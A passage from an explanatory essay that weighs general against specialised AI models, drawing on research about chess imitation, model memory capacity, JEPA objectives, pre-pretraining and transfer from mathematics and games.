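Goldfeder and colleagues see these models as an acknowledgement that breadth has limits, because the models "achieve their best performance through internal specialization". They therefore make an exception to their prediction about proteins and laundry, saying that one system might match the specialists at both if it contained specialised parts. This exception is large, because a hospital that gets correct diagnoses from its scans has no reason to care whether they come from a separate system or from a set of weights inside a bigger one.

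The popularity of routing is also weak evidence that fields interfere, because routing reduces computation even if they don't. Using two of 64 experts for a token takes about one thirty-second of the computation needed to run all of them, though the system still has to store all 64 in memory. The work that Goldfeder and colleagues cite on this design has "simple and efficient sparsity" in its title, which suggests that efficiency was a major reason for using it. Nothing in the method makes an expert correspond to a profession, either. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer that has them, so a single sentence about a lung may pass through dozens of experts, some of which also process sentences about contracts.

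### Contests between specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its designers chose the architecture and training for that one task, as DeepMind later did for mathematical proof with AlphaProof, and by 2021 AlphaFold had set a new standard of accuracy. But its serious competitors were other specialised methods, because no general model of the time could plausibly have competed. AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't show that a broader system with the same resources would have done worse.

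Competitive programming offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI entered a specialised version of its o1 model, called o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an early version of o3, a general reasoning model, later scored higher on the same six problems and passed the gold medal threshold with just 50 submissions. o1-ioi had generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, a separately scored part of a problem, and OpenAI had used a complicated strategy designed by people to select which ones to submit. o3 generated only 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI used a much simpler method to select from them.

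In its reasoning, o3 partly reproduced the strategy that engineers had designed by hand for its predecessor. The researchers credit large-scale reinforcement learning, through which o3 learned to write, check and improve its own solutions. Because o3 was a newer model with more of that training, the contest is an imperfect test of breadth. A version of o3 specialised for the IOI might have done better still. But the comparison does show that a general model could overtake a carefully specialised one within a single generation, without special preparation. A company considering a specialised system would have to ask how long the system's advantage was likely to last.

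Specialised preparation can still help a weaker general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. They built a harness, which is software that controls what a model sees and does during a task. Their harness, GenCluster, has the model write many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups, and submits solutions from them in turn. The model's knowledge remained general, and only the way the harness used it was specialised. Developers can add such a harness without retraining the model, so they don't have to choose strictly between a generalist and a specialist.

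Protein design, which means inventing a new protein rather than predicting the shape of an existing one, is a harder test for general models. OpenAI had earlier built a specialist model, GPT-4b micro, for work with proteins. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that OpenAI trained it on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function, and that it continued to improve with prompts as long as 64,000 tokens. By the summer of 2026, a general model could do much of the work surrounding protein design. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows and at reproducing published AI tools for biology.

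A protein-design workflow can include running specialised software, however, so a general model might carry out the workflow very well without being very good at inventing proteins itself. To find out what the general model contributes, researchers would have to give the same design problems to specialised models alone and test the proteins from both approaches in a laboratory.

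## Whether learning to predict everything gets in the way

A general model could win all of these contests and still waste much of its training on patterns that nobody needed. In *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, Lunt estimates from file sizes that the records of chess games hold at least 1,000 times as much information as the Stockfish engine. For videos of matches, the factor might be a million or a billion.

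The gap is even wider in the raw figures. In *CHSM8*, a report on a chess-playing network, Badanin (2026) counts 7.95 billion games in the archive of the website Lichess. Compressed, they take up 2.51 terabytes, over 600,000 times the size of a 4-megabyte engine. But Stockfish can be small because it searches a huge number of continuations before each move. A network that has to choose without searching needs to store much more judgement. Badanin mentions one with 270 million weights that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 without search. At two bytes per weight, that network would fill 540 megabytes. So part of the gap comes from playing without search and has nothing to do with bad moves.

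### Outplaying the players in the data

Learning to predict weak play need not limit a model to playing weakly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue the written records of Lichess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The networks saw moves and results but no board or rules, and they forfeited a game if they failed five times to produce a legal move. The networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 played at a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their data.

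They did so only when the researchers changed how the networks picked a move. A network of this kind gives each possible move a probability, *p*. A setting called temperature, τ, then turns that probability into

*p*^(1/τ) / Σ *p*^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves. At a temperature of 1 the network imitates the mixture of players it learned from. Near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest move.

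Suppose that players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and split the rest among six other moves, at 10% each. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's share rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and at 0.25 it is about 98%. A network that always picks the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players, and it is right every time even though they are usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that without lowering the temperature, the network can't beat the best player it learned from, at least if each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, because its average score is then the average of theirs.

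In real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the estimated chance of winning for the network that had learned from the weakest players. The gain averaged about 2 percentage points per position but was more than 5 in some positions, probably those where an ordinary player blunders.

The vote fails whenever a single error is more common than the right answer. Suppose that 40% of players still find the best move, but the other 60% all take the same poisoned pawn. A network that always plays the most likely move will then take the pawn every time, and will do worse in that position than the players it learned from.

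This may be why the third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays roughly like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less. They caution that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond any human expert.

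That caveat matters for superintelligence. If every radiologist overlooks the same faint sign, the predictions of a system that predicts their reports will omit it too, at any sampling temperature.

A model can still do better than a vote when its teachers know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text about an invented world, written by simulated experts. When the experts' errors were independent, a model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. Real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the researchers also tried experts who mostly wrote about what they knew. With enough of them, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

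Combining facts from different experts was harder. When a question needed one fact from each of two experts, the model answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a crude shortcut. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model that imitates its sources can therefore answer more questions than any one of them could, but only if the sources keep to their subjects, and people on the internet do that only some of the time.

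None of this shows whether weak play uses capacity that strong play could have used. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of whatever rating a user specifies. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal state, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and this hardly changed between the lowest rating and the highest. The network apparently has one set of concepts for both weak and strong play, and the rating affects what it does with them.

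If that is typical, learning to play badly as well interferes with strong play much less than Lunt's comparison of file sizes implies, though it still interferes somewhat. *Playing Dumb* tests fairly elementary concepts, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a related network relies on later stages of its processing when it imitates stronger players. Measuring the interference directly would require a second network of the same size trained only on strong play.

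### How much a model can hold

Useless patterns crowd out useful ones only if a network is short of space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much space networks have by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. They calculated how many bits of the data each network had stored, then added more data until the figure levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

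Other methods give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies, with facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. Their networks stored about 2 bits per weight if training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit if it presented each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data method with its own family of networks and got only about 0.8. Converted into bytes, the estimates come to:

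| Size of model | At 0.8 bits per weight | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.8 GB | 2 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 1 trillion weights | 100 GB | 250 GB | 450 GB |

A 4-megabyte chess engine would take up less than 0.002% of the 250 gigabytes in the middle column, though the comparison is rough because storing facts differs from storing a skill. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, if its training data repeated each fact often enough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less generous estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights. Even so, a large model has room for everything a radiologist knows and a great deal of useless information as well.

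But this capacity is tiny compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It therefore has to discard nearly all of the text, although Lunt describes such models as trying to stuff as much of reality as possible into their weights.

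Having more data than a network can memorise may even help, because the network can't get by on rote learning. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn patterns that applied to many.

The measurements don't resolve Lunt's objection that models abstract indiscriminately, because a full model still keeps whatever reduces its loss the most, whether or not anyone needs it.

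### When junk slows the learning of facts

The best experimental support for Lunt comes from a test in which seven eighths of the training text was junk. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their useful biographies with biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that each appeared less than once on average during training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the networks stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they had without the junk. More training narrowed the gap. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the networks stored a third as much as the junk-free networks had after 100, and at 1,000 they still stored slightly less.

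The networks learned practically nothing from the junk, so it didn't use up their capacity, but it slowed their learning of everything else. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning has much the same result as lost capacity, but a bigger model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

Two variations on the experiment were more favourable to broad training. When the junk repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, without telling the networks what it meant, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 presentations it disappeared. They compare this to putting a website's name at the top of each of its pages, which would let a model learn which sites are useful.

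A model trained to predict everything can therefore learn to discriminate between sources, but it learns to favour text whose facts come up often. If the only good description of a rare bone disease is on an obscure website full of advertisements, the model won't learn to favour it, because its facts aren't repeated elsewhere and the site isn't a trusted name. Yet a hospital might value that description more than a thousand familiar facts about Paris.

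The experiment is also an extreme case. A network can't predict one stranger's birthday from another's, so the junk data contained nothing to generalise from. Bad chess, by contrast, has a lot in common with good chess, and a badly written medical report still contains medical information, so a network can learn something useful from either.

### Objectives that leave things out

Images contain far more unwanted detail than text does. In a scan of a million pixels, a tumour might cover 400. If a network reconstructs the scan correctly except that the tumour's brightness is wrong by 10 units, the total squared error is 400 × 10² = 40,000. If it gets the tumour right but makes the rest of the scan one unit too bright, the error is about 1,000,000. A network that learns by reconstructing scans will therefore correct the overall brightness long before it learns anything about the tumour.

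Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found that this happens with ordinary photographs. They split a set of small images into components, ranked by how much of the variation between pixels each explained. A classifier given only the top components, which accounted for 90% of the variation, identified 45% of test images correctly. One given only the bottom components, which accounted for 20%, identified 55%. Networks that learn by reconstruction learn the top components first and the more informative ones last, if training goes on long enough. Training the network to fill in hidden parts of each image reduces the problem, by an amount that depends on the images and on the shape of the hidden parts.

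LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Goldfeder and colleagues favour. One network, the encoder, turns each frame of a video into a short list of numbers. A second network takes the list for the current frame and predicts the list for the next. Training compares this prediction with the next frame's actual list, not its pixels, so the encoder can leave out details that don't help with prediction. The encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same list, so designers add a penalty to prevent this.

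The method has produced useful systems. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one that learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. It could plan well enough for robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and move them. The system discards detail by design but still began with a very wide range of material, so a learner can evidently select what to learn and still learn broadly.

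Predicting pixels can also work well. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reconstruction model trained on 2 billion web images was competitive with methods that predict summaries. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses simplified versions of both approaches, in which networks learn from altered copies of each image. It finds that comparing summaries works better when the irrelevant part of the data is large, and that reconstruction works better when that part is small.

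They also found that both approaches depend on people to decide what is irrelevant. If a designer wants a network to ignore fog, the altered copies have to differ in something like fog. Enough data with human labels will eventually teach a network to ignore the fog whatever the alterations are, but no amount of unlabelled data makes up for badly chosen alterations. The designer therefore does part of the selecting before training begins.

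### Predictable and important are different things

A JEPA keeps what it can predict, and it can lose information that a task needs. *MotionJEPA* (2026) includes results on the video game Pong for a JEPA-based system that recorded the score almost perfectly but lost the ball. The score is easy to predict because it rarely changes from one frame to the next, but a player has to follow the ball. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the encoder tracked a ball that moved by itself but not one that the system had to steer.

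Pendharkar (2026) isolated the problem in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. In a series of small images, a patch in one corner switched at random between two states, and its current state determined which action would earn a reward. Behind it, a pattern moved in a regular way. After JEPA training, a probe could identify the patch's state from the encoder's summary only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Making the summary 64 times larger raised this to just 56%, so lack of space wasn't the cause. A network trained to reconstruct the whole image kept the patch's state, along with all the irrelevant information.

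That result shows that a more selective objective is not always an improvement, since the selective learner had thrown away information that later mattered and that the indiscriminate one had kept. But Pendharkar also found a remedy. When the encoder had to predict rewards as well, it kept the patch and dropped the irrelevant features. Labelling the reward on only 2% of the steps was enough for a probe to read the patch 77% of the time. This is close to Lunt's proposal that values decide what a learner keeps. However, the environments were deliberately tiny, and the reward depended on a single thing.

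A JEPA doesn't always discard a feature that is unpredictable. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) show mathematically in *Predictive Closure* that an ideal JEPA keeps the set of features that together best predicts its own future. A traffic light may change at random, but its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, so a system that tracks the cyclist benefits from tracking the light too. Experiments with artificial image sequences supported this result. However, the set that best predicts itself is not necessarily the set that a driver or a doctor needs.

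A further difficulty with text is that a report beginning "The biopsy shows that the tumour is" may continue with "benign" or "malignant". A system that has to predict a single summary will minimise its error by predicting something in between, which matches neither diagnosis. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that this makes the method a poor fit for language, and that it may push a network towards making the alternatives indistinguishable. Ordinary language models avoid the problem by giving each possible next word its own probability.

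Learning to predict everything may have drawbacks. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that predicting the next token makes a model devote some of its capacity to each author's wording and style. Learning to predict both the next token and the model's own next internal state may work better than learning either alone. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a language model with 1.3 billion weights answered more multiple-choice questions correctly when it learned to predict both than when it learned to predict only the next token.

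### Keeping only what affects the decision

MuZero, a DeepMind system that followed AlphaGo Zero, goes furthest in the direction Lunt recommends. It learned Go, chess, shogi and a range of Atari video games, and planned ahead without being given the rules to plan with. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and a possible move and produces the next list and any immediate reward. A third estimates from each list how well the game is going and which moves are worth considering.

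Training corrects only MuZero's predictions of rewards, its estimates of how the game is going and its choice of moves. The list of numbers doesn't have to resemble the board, so MuZero can drop any detail that doesn't affect these three things. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, because planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real game, even if the two have nothing else in common.

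This is efficient, but it ties the model to one purpose. A model built to win at chess doesn't need to learn which mistakes beginners tend to make, but a chess coach would want to know them. Maia-2 learned them by predicting the moves of ordinary players, and Lunt considers such prediction wasteful. MuZero also needs a score to learn from, which a game supplies automatically but a library of medical journals doesn't.

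### Choosing the data

Developers can do some of the selecting themselves by filtering the data. For the CHSM8 network, Badanin kept only about an eighth of the Lichess archive, using finished games between people rated at least 1,800 and cutting each game off once a player had less than 15 seconds left. The network, which has 210 million weights, reached a rating of 1,837 against a weakened version of Stockfish. Further training on 26 million games by players rated at least 2,200 raised this to 1,890. The original network also beat every comparable public model that Badanin tested, including one 13 times its size, although differences in design probably account for some of its advantage.

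Training on stronger players' games helped, but only modestly. Filtering raises the proportion of good moves in the data, but it can't remove a mistake that the remaining players share. In the poisoned pawn example, suppose that filtering out weak players raises the proportion who avoid the pawn from 40% to 45%. A network that always plays the most likely move would still take the pawn every time. If the proportion reached 51%, the network would always avoid it. A small change in the data can therefore have a large effect in some positions and none in others.

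A filter can also select for something that nobody intended. Lichess changed its definition of a "Classical" game in 2017. Badanin found that a filter relying on this label kept 28.8% of the games from January 2013 but only 0.6% of those from June 2026, and replaced it with a calculation based on the time each player had. A developer filtering web pages must judge quality without figures like the ratings and times in a chess archive, and a rule that favours polished prose might well discard the obscure page about the rare bone disease.

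### Whether training afterwards adds ability

People who favour starting broad place their main hope in selection after pretraining, but it helps only as much as the pretrained model allows. The experiment with Maia-2 shows how much ability a pretrained model can already have. Jiao and colleagues took chess positions in which the network blundered when it imitated weak players and found the best move when it imitated strong ones. They retrained only its final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and contains about 8% of the weights. When it imitated the lowest-rated players, the proportion of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

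The rest of the network was unchanged, so the new layer must have been using information that was already there. But the researchers had picked positions that the network could already solve at a higher setting. The experiment therefore shows that training can bring out a hidden ability, but it can't show whether training could create a new one. The researchers also supplied the right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to find them.

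The difference between bringing out an ability and adding one is less clear than it sounds. Suppose a pretrained model solves a kind of problem in 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95%. A tester who allowed 100 attempts and counted any success would conclude that the training had added almost no ability, because the pretrained model would already succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

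Now suppose that a task consists of 20 such problems in a row, and that one failure ruins it. The pretrained model would complete it about once in 10²⁶ attempts, and the trained model about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The pretrained model could already solve each problem sometimes, but it would practically never complete the whole task, so developers would have to reward the steps separately or begin with shorter tasks. If they can do that, making existing skills reliable is enough to produce abilities that the pretrained model effectively lacked.

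Reinforcement learning can also create ability instead of bringing out what is already there, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, which began with no skill at Go. But AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its developers would pay for, and few other fields allow that much practice.

A reward can also correct an error that everyone in the data shares, which neither voting nor filtering can do. Suppose the hospital rewards its system for diagnoses that later biopsies confirm, instead of for agreeing with its radiologists. If the system occasionally mentions the faint sign that they all overlook, and biopsies confirm its diagnoses, training will make it mention the sign more often. But the reward can't reinforce this behaviour if the system's earlier training never leads it to mention the sign.

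## Which fundamentals must be in place beforehand

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a system already does occasionally, so a system that specialises on demand can't start from nothing. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* proposes starting it with language, vision, logic and "common knowledge". Nobody knows beforehand which job will come up, so each of these fundamentals is worth installing only if it helps in many fields. Whether it does depends on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another.

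### One algorithm or many

An exploratory essay, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis holds that a single algorithm, not assembled from narrower ones, can deal efficiently with all the fields in the real world. The ensemble hypothesis holds that such an algorithm either doesn't exist or would be hopelessly inefficient, and that a general intelligence instead combines many narrow problem-solvers, which it selects or generates for each kind of problem.

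The hypotheses make opposite predictions about transfer. Suppose a system gets better at forecasting the weather. If the compact hypothesis is true, it should also get better at forecasting share prices and hospital admissions, because the same algorithm does all three. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, there is no reason to expect this, and the system has to learn each field separately. (One commenter asked why an AI shouldn't simply do that, given that many copies can learn at once.)

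The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis because the human brain looks like an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay also mentions evidence for more flexibility. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille.

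Another commenter pointed out that an ensemble might have a fixed set of specialised processes, or might build new ones for new kinds of task. If it can build them, getting better at building them will help in every field it enters later. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to include this case, but that a better builder would learn new fields faster without becoming more accurate in the old ones. The ability to learn could therefore transfer widely even if competence didn't. The commenter added that much of what a chess player learns concerns particular arrangements of pieces, which won't help with Go even if one algorithm learns both games.

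### What practice does for people

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. Only part of the improvement carried over. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share specific elements.

More recently, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet used meta-analyses to pool the results of many studies on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises. They looked for far transfer, meaning improvement at something quite unlike the training, such as schoolwork after chess lessons. People got better at what they practised and sometimes at very similar tasks. But when the comparison group had done something equally engaging, the benefit to distant skills was close to zero.

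The correlations among mental tests seem to support the opposite conclusion. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found the same pattern ever since. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at mentally rotating shapes, although the two tasks have little in common.

Both findings can be true because correlations describe differences between people, while transfer is a change within one person. Suppose each test score is the sum of two independent parts that vary equally between people, one shared across all tests and one specific to that test. Scores on any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.5. If everyone takes a chess course that adds ten points to the part specific to chess, every chess score rises by ten, no other score changes, and the correlation is still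 0.5.

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed that the correlation could also arise without a single general faculty, from an ensemble of many small abilities. If there are 100 independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 50, two tests will share about 25 of them, which again gives a correlation of about 0.5.

The studies of chess and music are also limited because the people in them already had language, memory and years of general experience, so a few months of lessons could add little to the abilities that many tasks share. A child who learns to read will later find it easier to learn history and chemistry, and a study of chess lessons can't detect that. The results are a good reason not to teach a system chess in the hope of making it a better radiologist, but they are weak evidence on whether it needs language.

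### Teaching a network structure before language

Researchers can start an artificial network from random weights and choose what it learns first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained a model with a billion weights on a formal language before training it on ordinary text. The language consists only of brackets. Every opening bracket must be closed, but pairs of different types may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. The model reached the same loss as one trained only on text, using a third fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues thought the brackets had taught it something about the structure of sentences.

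Later experiments make that explanation less likely. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the bracket course with models of up to 7 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. For the three smaller sizes they tried four mixtures of training data, and in 9 of the 12 combinations the course raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference. The improvements came only from courses that made the model better at retrieving something from much earlier in its input, and they didn't consistently go with better grammar.

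In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) isolated one of the things that transfers. They trained small networks on one kind of material, discarded everything tied to its vocabulary, and then trained them on English. They measured the benefit by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. After 10 million words of English, a network that had started with other English text had a perplexity 45% lower than one that had started with random weights. Starting with German reduced perplexity by 35%, Turkish by 37%, and brackets by only 11%, so most of the benefit of starting with English didn't come from knowledge of English.

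The benefit came from a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, called an induction circuit. If the text has contained "a b c" and "b" comes up again, the circuit predicts "c". One part of the network marks each token with a record of the token before it. When "b" reappears, a later part finds the token marked as having followed "b", which is "c", and copies it. The meaning of the tokens plays no role. When Fittschen and colleagues copied just the components of this circuit into a random network, the network got 79% of the benefit after 30 million words. When they used a version of the circuit written by hand, the network got all of the benefit.

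But a network trained only on English formed its own circuit after 15 to 30 million words, and the early advantage then shrank. By 300 million words, starting with brackets worked better. So an ability can be essential in every field and still not be worth teaching separately, because any network that reads a modest amount of text will learn it anyway.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, doubt that such courses are worth the computation. They gave models a fixed amount of computation and used between 1% and 10% of it on brackets, on grids of symbols that change according to a rule, on artificial lookup exercises, or on computer code. None of these models predicted text better than a model trained only on ordinary text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better than adding any of the artificial material. Bracket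 and grid courses helped when they were added to a small amount of text training instead of replacing part of it, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens. The models also forgot much of what the courses had taught them.

Stern and colleagues cite earlier evidence that code improves reasoning outside programming. Their experiment doesn't contradict that evidence, since it tested code as a separate first stage rather than as part of the general mixture. They also disagree less with Yamaguchi and colleagues than it first appears. Yamaguchi and colleagues report better benchmark scores but don't claim better prediction of text, and they didn't vary how they chose the random starting weights. When Stern and colleagues varied this, a better choice eliminated the difference the grids had made.

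*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for logic. The researchers generated formal derivations from 247 rules, such as inferring Q from "P implies Q" and P, and trained a model with 254 million weights to produce the next step. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. On 17 tasks that included word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simpler skills, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for a model that had started with brackets and 77.3% for one that had started with text. It predicted text only about 1% better. The comparison somewhat favours the models that had not started with text, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one such model had reached 80%. The model is also tiny by current standards.

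In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped general pretraining and trained networks with random initial weights only on worked solutions, either to about 3.2 million mathematical problems or to about 2.6 million programming problems. A model with 7 billion weights answered 43% of the questions in a difficult American mathematics competition. Fully pretrained models did better by 8 to 20 points. Pretraining with less than 0.1% of the usual computation closed up to 84% of the gap, though it slightly worsened the results of the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion weights.

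This seriously challenges the idea that excelling in one field requires training on broad data. But solutions of this kind often come from other models that were trained on very broad data. If these did, the breadth came from the teacher model, and a new field in which nobody has yet written millions of solutions would have no such teacher. The tests also resembled the training, so they don't show how well the models would do at anything else.

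### What carries over from mathematics and games

Developers who train models on mathematics often hope that the reasoning will be useful elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models and found that whether it was useful elsewhere depended largely on the training method. For a controlled comparison, they then trained two copies of a model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematical problems. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's correct solutions and trained the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

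Both methods raised the average score in mathematics, from 27.7% to 49.8% with fine-tuning and 53.8% with reinforcement learning. They also raised the average for other reasoning tasks, in areas such as science, programming and medicine, from 30% to 45% with fine-tuning and 51% with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in conversation, reinforcement learning raised the score from 45.7% to 53.2%, but fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1%.

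Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every word of someone else's solution, including habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with mathematics. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own solutions, so it keeps many of its other habits. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less, and that it mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so". This can't be the full explanation, because the two methods changed the model's internal state by similar amounts on tasks that need little reasoning. Their measure of that change was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning, even though the first model had improved and the second had lost half its ability.

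Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. On a planning benchmark, the original model scored about 11%, and every trained version scored between 65% and 70%. Such a large jump after training only on mathematics, with either method, suggests that the original model often failed to give its answers in the required form.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, looked at transfer in more directions. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, and tested it on all four. The figures are gains in percentage points:

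| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for its logic. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining but very few problems like those in the logic and puzzle sets. If they are right, training on logic helped the model make better use of mathematics it had already learned. The order of training also mattered, because later fields sometimes interfered with earlier ones.

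The same explanation may apply to *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which models improved at mathematics by playing games. Each model played noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, with only the result as a reward. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights raised its average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. With poker alone, it reached 43.4%. A larger Qwen model also gained about ten points, but a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only two.

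Liu and colleagues used another model to look for the same habits in the games and the mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematical solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematical problems call for it. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory quite well, since the games helped where they shared a specific method with the new task. The models also probably hadn't just become better at setting out their answers, because playing against random opponents didn't produce the improvement.

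Other work from 2026 has found similar transfer, with similar limits. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that learning from searches through game positions raised the average score on six mathematical benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, though the effect varied with the model and its settings. *Stratagem* (2026) tries to improve transfer by rewarding abstract reasoning during games over tricks that work in only one game, and reports its largest gains in competition mathematics.

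*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that improved at hard mathematics after further training on puzzles alone. Studying worked puzzles gave it habits of planning, checking and backtracking. Reinforcement learning then made it pursue each approach for longer, but also made it less likely to abandon one. A bonus for unusual solutions preserved some of the backtracking and improved the transfer to mathematics.

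All these experiments measure competence. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) comes closer to measuring the capacity to learn, because it trained a model to use a teacher's comments to correct its mistakes in mathematics. Without a teacher, the model then did 12.5% better at navigating mazes and 19% better at a word-grouping puzzle. On a code-editing test it scored 18.67, compared with 12.15 for a model trained on single answers and 21.33 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is some evidence for the commenter's idea that a system can get better at adapting in general, even if most of what it learns is specific to one field.

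### How far one number describes a model

If abilities were largely separate, a model's score in one field would say little about its score in another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number could describe a model. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

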